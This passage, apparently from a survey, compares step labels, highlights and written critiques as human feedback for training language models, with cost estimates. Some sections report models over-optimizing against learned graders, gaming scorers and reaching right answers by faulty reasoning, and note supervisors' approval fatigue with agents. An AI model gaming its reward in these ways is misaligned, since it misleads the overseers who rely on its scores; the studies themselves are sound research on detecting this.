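They then had a model with 70 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on demonstrations, write 96 solutions to each test problem. The table shows how often the chosen solution was wrong, and how often a right answer rested on faulty reasoning:

| How they chose among the 96 | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
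|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Step labels added little to what outcome labels had achieved, and the difference in the last column is well within the disagreement between raters. The researchers also began training the process reward model from the finished outcome model, so its result doesn't come from the 1,560 solutions alone.

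The outcome model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing sound steps was easier to learn than working out the answer. If so, the free final-answer labels already provided much of what the annotators were paid for. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

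Models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. One model, trained only on whether its final answers were right, wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the correct total of 12. Models trained this way had faulty reasoning behind 19.8% of their right answers, compared with 11.4% for the model trained on demonstrations, although their final answers were about equally accurate.

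Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a stronger model, GPT-4, and the harder problems in the MATH dataset. Their labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases. In the first phase, labelers rated several possible next steps and could write their own if all were bad. Some solutions then went on for many reasonable steps without making progress, while others needed constant correction. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels. For the rest, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and ended each task at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

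The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when the process reward model selected from 1,860 solutions per problem, a higher share than with an outcome reward model or majority voting. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, accuracy was 72.9% with the process reward model, 63.8% with the outcome model and 61.3% with majority voting.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. A clean one would have needed far more human labels, so the researchers simulated them by using their large process reward model to label solutions for smaller models. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data, from one solution per problem to 200. The same curves may explain the 2022 result, because a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

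### Choosing which solutions to label

To keep flags informative as the model improved, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labelers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which reached a wrong final answer but got a high score from the current reward model. In each of these, the reward model must have scored at least one step incorrectly.

In the simulation, a small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labeling, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong ones, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of those that remained. Selecting solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting them at random.

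That figure is based on the number of solutions labeled, and the labeler was a model, which works at the same speed on everything. A person may take longer to find a mistake that fools a reward model, or may miss it. At equal accuracy, the method stops saving human time if the selected solutions take 2.6 times as long to label as random ones. The method also requires a known final answer, since otherwise the developer can't tell which convincing solutions are wrong.

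### Labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human labelers with an automated method. To label a step, a model completes the solution from that point several times, and a program counts how many completions reach the right answer. This takes a lot of computing but costs far less than human annotation.

These labels measure whether a model can reach the right answer from a given step, which is slightly different from whether the step is correct. Suppose a model completes the museum answer eight times from line six, and in one completion it corrects 1,124 to 1,224 and reaches $16.53. Under a common rule, that one success is enough to label line six correct. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this failure, in which the completing model repairs a wrong step. A correct step can also be labeled wrong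 because a weak model makes mistakes after it.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, show that a developer can get similar scores without any extra completions. They train a model to predict, from each partial solution, whether the finished solution was right (*y* = 1) or wrong (*y* = 0), and minimize the squared error. If the same opening appears in *n* solutions and *k* of them end correctly, the best score *f* for that opening satisfies

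$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2(f - y_i) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{k}{n}$$

This is an estimate of the chance of finishing correctly from that point. They argue that this chance is more useful for steering a model while it writes than knowing whether the steps so far are right. It is less useful for locating a mistake.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models trained on labels from different sources. In one test, each model picked the best of eight solutions. In the other, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The score for this second test combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without errors.

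| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of eight | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A model acting as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, despite being the smallest set. They gave no such advantage in picking answers, where a majority vote scored 66.2% and beat all four reward models. The sources also differed in their problems and solutions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of human labeling.

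The human advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the completions and the judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of them. A reward model of the same size trained on the filtered data scored 73.5 at finding errors and 67.6% at picking answers, beating the model trained on human labels at both.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a reward model on the solutions in PRM800K without using human labels or known answers. They trained it on the plausibility that an ordinary language model assigned to each possible position of the first error, judging many solutions together. For comparison, they trained a second reward model in the same setup on the human labels. The two models scored 60.1% and 60.0% at picking the best of eight answers.

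The label-free version worked better as a reward for reinforcement learning. One model over-optimized against the human-labeled version and collapsed in fewer than 50 training iterations, but it completed training against the label-free version. Another model eventually failed with both. The label-free version is worse at locating errors, averaging about 48 on the test where the filtered labels gave 73.5, but that mattered little for these uses.

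Other substitutes suit particular tasks. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step several times and combines the results. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes labels from formal proof tools and from running code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with programmed checks, which need no labels. The paper argues that a model can't game these checks the way it can game a learned scorer. For mathematics and code, a developer now has little reason to pay people for step labels in bulk.

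### What human flags still add

The automatic methods still need to be tested against human labels. ProcessBench, the error-finding test in the table above, consists of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. *LSR-Ben* (2026) introduced a similar test for logic and science. Three annotators each identified the first wrong step and wrote down the cause. When they disagreed, they saw one another's answers and reasons and tried again, and the researchers discarded any solution on which no two annotators could agree. This process is too slow for training data but practical for a test set that many projects will reuse.

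People can also audit automatic labels before a developer relies on them. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers read 450 automatic labels and corrected 46, or 10.2%. If the labels are roughly independent, the true rate of disagreement is probably between about 7% and 13%, which is precise enough for most decisions. However, the reviewers could see the existing labels, so they may have missed some errors they would have caught by labeling from scratch.

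An audit of step labels is more useful if it reports each kind of step separately. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to search for documents and answer from them. The researchers labeled 50 solutions themselves and agreed with the automatic labels 84% of the time. A second audit, by a frontier model, measured agreement for each kind of step using kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the labeler has to judge whether a thought added anything useful.

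Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning are the obvious ones for people to check, because labels derived from final answers are least reliable there. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on such solutions. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the faulty step 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels and 53.9% for their own model.

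But these cases are hard for people too. When Uesato and colleagues asked two raters to find the first wrong step in their training solutions, the raters' agreement (kappa) was 0.915, but it fell to 0.34 when the question was whether all the reasoning behind a right answer was sound. Raters still gave the same verdict 87% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because most of these solutions were sound. A developer who buys flags on such cases should budget for at least two labelers per solution.

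### When the error shows up late

A first-error flag is supposed to mark where the reasoning went wrong, which may be earlier than where the error shows. Suppose the museum answer had begun "People: 132", leaving out the teachers. A labeler might miss this, since 132 appears in the question, and instead flag line two, where 132 ÷ 48 gives 2.75 coaches. Rounding up to three would make line two look sensible, but the error would still be in line one.

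A late flag also makes earlier labels wrong. Training treats every line above the flag as correct, so the reward model would learn to give "People: 132" a good score.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, studied this problem in models that check other models' reasoning. The usual checker tests whether the earlier steps support each step, and reports the first one that fails. Their method also tests whether each step can support the next. Where the two results conflict, it splits the passage into smaller steps and checks again. It then lists a few possible origins of the error, rewrites each in turn to see whether the inconsistency goes away, and picks the most likely one.

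The benefit grew with the length of the reasoning. On an artificial arithmetic task, the method scored slightly below a standard step-by-step checker on the shortest problems (98.4% against 99.4%) and well above it on the longest (56.5% against 46.6%). On medical reasoning with planted errors, one of the four models tested located 40% of the errors instead of 28%, but it also raised more false alarms, passing 71% of the sound solutions instead of 82%. On grade-school problems the gains were small, and one model did not improve.

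All of these checkers were models, so the results don't show how often people flag too late. They are still a reason for a developer to change the instructions so that, before submitting a flag, labelers check whether an earlier line caused the problem. This adds a few seconds on a ten-line answer and more on a long one, where the risk of flagging too late is also greater.

### Marking passages in a long answer

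Mathematical solutions come in steps, most of which are right or wrong. A long answer about a restaurant review doesn't divide this way, but a reader can still highlight the parts she dislikes. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) tested whether these highlights are worth adding to a pairwise comparison in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote two responses to each question. In a pilot, three annotators explained in their own words what they liked and disliked, and the researchers turned these comments into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then highlighted passages and ticked reasons such as "too wordy" or "factually wrong" before choosing the better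 response.

The dataset covers 277 responses, with 1,303 disliked passages (4.7 per response) and 145 liked ones. The highlights averaged about 80 words, long enough that many covered a whole paragraph.

Llama then revised its own responses, using the annotator's reasons to fix one disliked passage at a time, from first to last. Each revision became the preferred answer in a pair with the version before it. Two responses with an average of 4.7 dislikes each yield 9.4 such pairs, and the annotator's choice between the two responses adds one more, for a total of 10.4 pairs instead of the one that comparison alone would have yielded.

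Comparing and marking a pair of responses took 455 seconds, about 9% longer than the 419 seconds for comparing alone. In 100 hours, a team could compare about 859 pairs, or compare and mark about 791. Annotators spent most of the time reading a difficult question and two long answers, and they could draw on the same reading to make the marks.

The 36 extra seconds are surprisingly few, since each pair received about ten highlights and 40 ticks, or less than a second per action. Either marking replaced some of the deliberation that a bare comparison requires, or the two timings came from different mixes of people and pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues favor the first explanation, because annotators already have to form reasons when they choose. Marking would probably add proportionally more time on simpler material, where choosing is quick.

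### Where the improvement came from

The researchers trained Llama on different selections of this data and had four people compare the results on 40 new questions. They converted 263 such judgments into Elo scores, and a GPT-4-based judge scored a larger set of 138 questions:

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, people | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on the final revisions only | – | 1377 | 1353 |
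| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against first revision | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against final revision | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each revision against the last, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each revision against the last, all | 1,303 | **1634** | **1629** |

The best model's 169-point lead over ordinary comparisons means that people should prefer its answers about 73% of the time. But the 95% interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81%. The gap was clearer with the AI judge, at 253 points. This makes a real difference more likely, although the judge's preferences may not match people's.

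The paper describes the efficiency gain as a rise from 1612 to 1634 for 9% more annotation time. But both of those models used the marked passages, so they needed the same annotation time. The scores that match the claim are 1465 and 1634.

Those two models differed in more than their feedback, however. All the models trained on revisions first went through supervised fine-tuning on the final revised responses, and the one trained on ordinary comparisons did not. The model that received only this fine-tuning scored slightly below the original, but the stage may still have provided a better starting point for the preference fine-tuning that followed, as a few demonstrations did in the study by Raghavendra and colleagues. Training on the ordinary comparisons from the same fine-tuned starting point would show whether it did. The difference in training matters less to someone deciding what to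 buy, because a developer who pays only for comparisons has no revised responses to fine-tune on.

The larger number of pairs explains little of the gain. When CH-Wang and colleagues cut the 1,303 pairs to 277, the score fell by only 14 points, well within the margin of error. They caution against judging the value of a reading by how many pairs it yields. Which revisions the model is trained on seems to matter more. With 277 pairs each, revisions from anywhere in the responses scored 95 points higher than revisions of the first disliked passage alone.

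They also suggest that marking one passage per response might work well, which would save time. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because the model trained on 277 sampled pairs had already been fine-tuned on responses in which Llama had fixed every marked passage.

On 100 items that all four annotators labeled, they agreed moderately about which response was better (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all about which exact passages to mark and why. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the low overlap isn't real disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might well endorse marks they hadn't made themselves. A developer could check this cheaply by showing annotators one another's marks and asking whether they agree. If they mostly disagree, the model is learning the tastes of the particular annotators who made the marks.

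Neighboring versions in a series of revisions share almost all their text, and training on them with DPO sometimes broke the model completely. The researchers got their results with a DPO variant designed for pairs that differ only slightly.

CH-Wang and colleagues did not test whether Llama could find and fix the weak passages in the same responses without human marks, so the gain could come more from the revising than from the marking. They leave this experiment, the most relevant one to an oversight budget, for future work. They also haven't tried the method on models larger than eight billion parameters, and a stronger model might need less help finding its own weak passages. They did not test highlights without the ticked reasons either, where Llama would have had to infer what was wrong with each passage.

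## Written critiques

Highlighting a passage and ticking a reason is close to writing a critique, but a labeler who explains the problem in her own words can also tell the developer things that are not on the checklist. The developer can use her text to guide a revision or a grading rubric, to set rewards for the particular words she commented on, or to train another model to grade outputs as she would.

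### Learning from revisions

If a model uses the museum critique to redo lines six to ten itself, the labeler writes two sentences instead of five lines. Critiques save more writing on longer outputs, since a comment on a website with thousands of lines of code can still be two sentences long.

Wang and colleagues collected reviews of 81,642 chatbot responses for HelpSteer3, the project whose editors often ignored the reviews. Each review had to open with a rating, such as "The response is mostly helpful", and be two to ten sentences long. The average length was 438 characters, or about 70 words. Three to five people reviewed each response, and the researchers kept the three reviews whose ratings agreed most, because outliers tended to be mistaken. They trained one model to write reviews like these and another to edit responses based on them.

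To find out whether the reviews mattered, they also trained an editor on the same human edits without showing it any reviews. They applied each editor to an existing chatbot's answers and scored the results on two automatic tests:

| System | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Chatbot reviewing and editing its own answers | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained editor without reviews | 67.4 | 84.5 |
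| Trained editor with reviews | 64.4 | 86.4 |

The editor did slightly better without written critiques on easy prompts, but on hard prompts it improved the answers only when it had critiques. The hard-prompt scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.9-point difference is only suggestive. If it is real, a developer should reserve written critiques for hard prompts and have the model revise its answers to easy ones without them.

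Many of the trained model's reviews described a response without suggesting any improvement. The researchers estimate that the editor could act on only about two in ten. The model had learned from human reviews, so some of those probably had the same problem. A developer's instructions should therefore ask labelers what to change as well as what they think.

Fine-tuning the chatbot on the edited answers also raised its score on the hard prompts from 85.0 to 88.4, with no reviewer or editor running. However, those answers came from an expanded system that wrote eight drafts, edited them all and kept the one a scoring model rated best, so the critiques account for only part of the gain.

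### Critiques of websites from four sources

Human critiques are worth buying only if they teach a model more than cheaper critiques do. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, tested this on 200 websites built by two models. Twenty-four people attempted one task on each of 15 sites while a browser extension recorded their screens, then reviewed the recordings and wrote comments. Gemini 3.8 watched the same recordings and listed usability problems, including moments when the user seemed confused. An AI agent tried the tasks in a browser and wrote its own critiques, and a coding agent read each site's source code without opening the site.

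A coding agent then repaired the websites, once for each source of critiques. The model has to start from a request, but a repair starts from existing code, so it can't serve as a demonstration on its own. The researchers therefore replayed the session in which the model had built the site, traced each changed line to the step that last wrote it, and edited that step. The model then trained on the edited session, which led straight to the repaired site.

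Each trained model built 14 new websites, and an agent attempted 184 tasks on them:

| Source of critiques | Critiques collected | Tasks completed, Inkling Small | Tasks completed, Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Source code | 2,979 | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Agent using the site | 544 | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| People's written comments | 341 | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Recordings of people | 585 | 84.8% | 90.8% |

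Six annotators also compared the new websites in pairs, and for both models they rated the version trained on recordings highest. The confidence intervals for these ratings overlap, so the order could change in a larger study.

The 355 recordings took little human time, about seven and a half hours in total, or 76 seconds each. But Gemini added its own judgments to them, and the agent's critiques, which involved no humans, did nearly as well. The recordings' advantage was four tasks out of 184 for one model and two for the other, so the study provides little evidence that the human time made a difference. The written comments did less well, perhaps partly because there were fewer of them.

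Critiques based on source code repaired the existing sites at least as well as critiques from any other source, raising task completion from 81% to 86% for one model's sites and from 94% to 97% for the other's. But the models trained on these repairs did worst. The coding agent had listed about 15 problems per site, which led to the largest rewrites, and many of the changes may have made no difference to users. A developer who chooses critiques by how well they repair the original output can therefore choose the wrong ones for training.

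### Rewarding particular words

A revision spreads the labeler's advice across the whole output, including the parts that were already right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, instead turn a critique into rewards for the words it concerns. Words in a passage that the critique praises get a reward δ of +1, words in a passage it faults get −1, and all others get 0. At its simplest, the training program changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

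$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the *t*-th word of the answer to question *x*, and the gradient ∇ is the change that would make that word more likely, given the words before it. In the museum answer, training would make "1,124" less likely and leave the sound lines alone or make them more likely. The full method adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model and passes some of each reward back to earlier words.

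GPT-4o wrote most of the critiques and picked out the passages. A smaller model learned to do both and supplied the rewards during training. On a set of Reddit posts, the researchers compared the resulting summaries with human ones by ROUGE-L, the measure of word overlap:

| Training signal | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Reward on most words | 0.196 |
| Imitating revised summaries | 0.259 |
| One score per summary | 0.262 |
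| Passages GPT-4o chose without explaining first | 0.275 |
| Passages from human feedback | 0.286 |
| Passages GPT-4o chose after writing a critique | 0.291 |

Writing the critique first led to better choices of which passages to mark. The effect was larger in programming, where the method solved 66.1% of problems with critiques and 59.2% without them. Ordinary reinforcement learning solved 62.5%. Human feedback did about as well as GPT-4o's, so a developer has little reason to pay people for critiques of short summaries. The paper also reports that marking passages instead of labeling every word reduces annotation by 85 to 90%, but it measures this by the amount of text a model has to generate, not by human time.

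The method has trouble with critiques of omissions. In the paper's example, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection. No words in the summary correspond to the missing fear, and GPT-4o instead marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. Training would then discourage two phrases that may be accurate. For omissions, it is better to use the critique to revise the summary, because a revision can add the missing sentence.

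### Training a grader on critiques

A revision or a word-level reward uses a critique only on the output it was written for, but a grader that learns from critiques can score many thousands of outputs that no person reads. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how few expert critiques such a grader needs. They were interested in tasks where experts can still judge the work but only have time to judge a little of it.

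In one setting, the small model Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal in about 1,000 words. Stronger Claude models acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique of each output and then giving it a score from 0 to 100. Each grader started as a copy of the model it graded, so it was no more capable than that model.

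The researchers first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They treated that improvement as the full performance gap and measured how much of it each cheaper method could recover:

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
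| Rubric based on critiques | 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The rubric method is a loop of training, stopping and fresh feedback:

1. The model writes new outputs, and the expert critiques and scores some of them.
2. A strong model studies ten of the critiques and writes a grading rubric. It does this 10 or 20 times, and the researchers combine the three rubrics that agree best with the expert on 800 to 960 other outputs.
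3. The model trains for 50 steps on the scores that the grader gives when it follows those rubrics.
4. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If the scores have held up, training continues for another 50 steps. If they have clearly fallen, over-optimization has set in, and the loop returns to the first step.

Agreement with the expert in the second step has a specific meaning. If training makes each output more or less likely in proportion to the grader's verdict on it, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

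$$\Delta J \approx \eta \; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}} \, A_{\text{grader}}\right]$$

where η is the size of the training step, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score, and $A_{\text{grader}}$ is how far the grader's score lies above its average for that prompt. Training should therefore help whenever the expert tends to like the outputs that the grader rates above average. In practice, this estimate was too optimistic and often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling, so the direct checks in the fourth step were necessary.

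Those checks and the choice of rubrics used most of the expert samples but required only scores. Each rubric drew on just ten critiques, so a developer paying people could buy a few careful critiques for the rubric and plain scores for everything else. The gains from rubrics were limited, though. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round, and for research plans a rubric did no better than the grader's original instructions. Choosing outputs on which the grader was unsure or disagreed with the expert worked no better than choosing them at random.

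Fine-tuning the grader worked much better. The researchers trained it to reproduce the expert's whole critique and then the score, and updated it with fresh critiques at fixed intervals, without waiting for signs of over-optimization. The initial training required thousands of critiques, because training on a small number reduced the grader's agreement with the expert. For stories, the version that recovered the whole gap used 20,000 critiques at the start and 10,000 more at each update.

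The written critiques mattered a great deal. The researchers trained another story grader on the same number of samples but gave it only the scores. After each update to this grader, the model over-optimized against it within 200 steps. A grader that saw only the critiques worked as well as one that saw both, so developers may not need to collect numerical scores alongside critiques. The test of scores alone covered only Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear whether a stronger grader would need the text as much.

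Ye and Benton also restarted story training from the beginning with graders saved at different points. Graders that had seen critiques of outputs from later in training recovered the full gap, but one that had seen only critiques of the original model's stories did not. A developer should therefore reserve part of the budget for feedback on outputs produced later in training.

These savings are in samples, which took no human time because the experts were models. The 50-fold saving left about 3,000 samples, so direct training would have needed roughly 150,000. Even the version that saved two-thirds of those needed around 50,000 critiques. Collecting that many is feasible for a project the size of HelpSteer3 but not for a handful of specialists. The study also covered only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

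### What an explanation costs

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 32 trained annotators as they made 4,200 judgments about pairs of chatbot replies. Choosing one reply, or neither, took 56 to 57 seconds on average. Afterwards the annotators watched replays of their own sessions and explained aloud how they understood the conversation, what they thought of the replies and why they made their choice. This took another 4.6 minutes for judgments of helpfulness and 5.1 for harmlessness.

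If a judgment takes time *J*, including the reading, and an explanation adds time *E*, then explained judgments save time only if they reduce the number needed by a factor of more than

$$\frac{J + E}{J} = 1 + \frac{E}{J}$$

At these timings the factor is about six. The threefold saving on stories in Ye and Benton's results would therefore double the hours a person spends, while the tenfold saving on research plans would cut those hours by about 40%.

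Asking for a critique increases the time per output by a smaller factor when the output takes a long time to read. Suppose a person needs four minutes to read a story, one to score it and five to write a critique (invented numbers). Adding the critique doubles the time per story, whereas it would multiply it by six if reading took no time. If critiques also cut the number of samples needed to a third, the total hours fall by a third. Critiques are therefore a better use of the budget on long, difficult outputs than on short chats.

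Marking passages added only 36 seconds per pair in the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, even though annotators marked about ten passages per pair. They did so while still deciding which response was better. A highlight also shows where the problem is without a description, and ticking a reason is quicker than writing a sentence. The annotators in the later study had already made their decisions, so they had to reconstruct their reasoning and then put all of it into words. The two studies used different material, and a spoken account of a whole decision is much longer than a typical critique. Typing a 70-word review like those in HelpSteer3 would take less than two minutes at 40 words a minute. A developer can probably save time by asking for two or three sentences during the first reading.

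He and colleagues also tested what the explanations were worth. They showed a language model between one and eight of a person's judgments and had it predict her other choices. The table gives its average accuracy:

| Information about each judgment | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choice and record of mouse and screen activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choice and spoken explanation | 50.5% | 53.7% |

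Explanations helped a little, and extra plain judgments could not easily have replaced them, because going from four examples to eight made almost no difference across the whole experiment. But the predictions were not reliably better than always guessing each person's most common answer. The researchers also acknowledge that people may explain a choice afterwards differently from how they made it.

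The record of mouse movements, scrolling, clicks and pauses took no extra time to collect, but it made the predictions worse. A pause over a paragraph might mean that the reader was interested, doubtful or simply slow, whereas a reader who deliberately highlights text is expressing an opinion. Recordings were much more useful in the website study, probably because watching a user search for the checkout button shows that it is hard to find. Gemini also described each problem in words before any training, while the model predicting people's choices had to interpret a raw list of events.

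### When a critique can beat a score

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) analyze mathematically how much faster a learner can improve with critiques than with scores. The learner repeatedly makes an attempt and reads feedback on it, but never sees the attempt's true score. It has a set of hypotheses about the task, each of which implies a score for every possible attempt. It can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a piece of feedback, so feedback helps by ruling hypotheses out.

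They measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest series of attempts in which, before each attempt, two hypotheses fit all the feedback so far but disagree about the next score by more than a set tolerance. A small dimension means that feedback on a few attempts is enough to determine the scores of all the others.

Suppose the learner has to find a ten-line solution, with 20 candidates for each line. The paper's results give these approximate upper limits on the dimension:

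| Feedback on each attempt | General formula | Ten lines, 20 candidates each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | 20¹⁰ | 10 trillion |
| Number of the first wrong line | 20 × 10 | 200 |
| Number of the first wrong line and what it should be | 10 | 10 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 |

If feedback shows only that a solution is wrong, the learner may have to try every combination of candidate lines. If the feedback also locates the first mistake, the learner can solve one line at a time. With a critique that also gives the correct line, as the museum critique does, the learner doesn't have to search through candidates.

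Critiques are guaranteed to be no harder to learn from than scores if they meet one condition. Let η be the true hypothesis and η′ any other. Let ℓ measure how badly a hypothesis fits a critique *o* of attempt *a*, from 0 for a perfect fit to 1, and let ℓ_min be the lowest average misfit that any hypothesis achieves. There must be a constant *C* such that

$$\left(r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)\right)^2 \le C \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(a, o, \eta') - \ell_{\min}(a)\right]$$

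The left side is the squared difference between the scores that the two hypotheses give the attempt. So if a false hypothesis gets the score wrong, the critiques must on average count against it, and more strongly when the error is larger. A critique that includes the score satisfies this. To be better than a score alone, a critique must also rule out hypotheses that the score leaves open, for example by locating the mistake.

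Vague critiques fail the condition. "The working needs more care" fits almost any hypothesis about the museum problem, so it rules out almost nothing. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite. The fixed opening in HelpSteer3 partly protects against this, because even a reviewer who writes a vague critique has already given a rating.

Wrong critiques do limited damage if the errors are random. The theory requires only that the true hypothesis fit the feedback best on average, so a labeler who sometimes names the wrong line slows learning but doesn't permanently mislead the learner. Systematic errors are worse, as when a labeler complains about length whether or not it matters. In the procedure Xu and colleagues analyze, the total score lost over *T* attempts grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the dimension, so the average loss per attempt shrinks toward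 zero. If the feedback, or the model interpreting it, is biased by up to Δ, the bound on average loss rises by an amount proportional to √Δ. More critiques with the same bias don't reduce that amount, and halving it requires cutting the bias to a quarter.

The theory counts attempts at a single problem, not hours of labeling or success on new problems. The researchers tried their procedure on Battleship and Minesweeper by having a language model propose several hypotheses at once. The model scored higher this way than when it reasoned from one hypothesis at a time, but the test involved no training and no human critics.

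By this measure, a demonstration is always the best feedback, because it solves the problem in one attempt. A person who can quickly write a good solution should do so, at least if that problem is all that matters. Critiques become useful when she can't write one. Someone who could never write a ten-step proof may still recognize the first bad step and know what should replace it, and ten rounds of such advice could lead a model to the whole proof.

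## How cost and accuracy change as tasks get harder to demonstrate

People who could give a useful critique may be unable to write a good solution because the task involves too much reading, requires expertise they lack, or depends on an idea nobody has found yet. Each of these obstacles raises the price of feedback in a different way.

### Length, expertise and discovery

Suppose a labeler who is paid $30 an hour writes memos based on a short report. She needs 10 minutes to read the report, 2 to read a draft memo, and 3 to find the main fault in a draft or choose between two drafts. Writing a memo takes her 30 minutes, repairing one takes 10, and writing a critique takes 3. These invented figures give the prices in the first column below. Each of the other columns changes one assumption: the report takes 200 minutes to read, the work requires a lawyer who charges $150 an hour, or a good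 memo depends on an idea that takes 10 hours to find.

| Kind | Ordinary memo | Long report | Lawyer needed | Idea to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | $20.00 | $115.00 | $100.00 | $320.00 |
| Correction | $12.50 | $107.50 | $62.50 | $312.50 |
| Step-level flag | $7.50 | $102.50 | $37.50 | $7.50 |
| Pairwise comparison | $8.50 | $103.50 | $42.50 | $8.50 |
| Critique | $9.00 | $104.00 | $45.00 | $9.00 |

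The long report adds $95 to every price. A demonstration costs more than twice as much as a comparison for the ordinary memo, but only 11% more for the long report.

Using the lawyer for every kind of feedback multiplies each price by five, so the ratios stay the same. But some tasks need an expert for only some kinds of feedback. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to write the code, but a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. On such a task, the developer needs experts only for demonstrations and corrections, and the other three kinds of feedback keep their ordinary price.

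Flags, comparisons and critiques stay cheap on tasks that require finding an idea only if the labeler can recognize a good one. A critique such as "this argument doesn't cover tenants" costs $9, but one that supplies the missing argument costs about as much as a demonstration.

Many real tasks are hard in more than one way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the demands of supervising an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself using software tools. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and the supervisor has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would. Supervisors often develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

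### Reading a whole book

Wu and colleagues estimated how much labeler time it would have taken to collect feedback on whole books without dividing them into passages. Their labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary, more than 50 times as long as one of the project's short summarization tasks took. In the time they spent on 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons for those short tasks, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

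Switching to single comparisons would have saved little time, because reading takes up nearly all of it. As with short passages, the large saving comes from making many judgments after one reading. For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 books and then rated three summaries from each of six models. Spread over those 18 ratings, 12 hours of reading comes to 40 minutes per rating. The two labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better.

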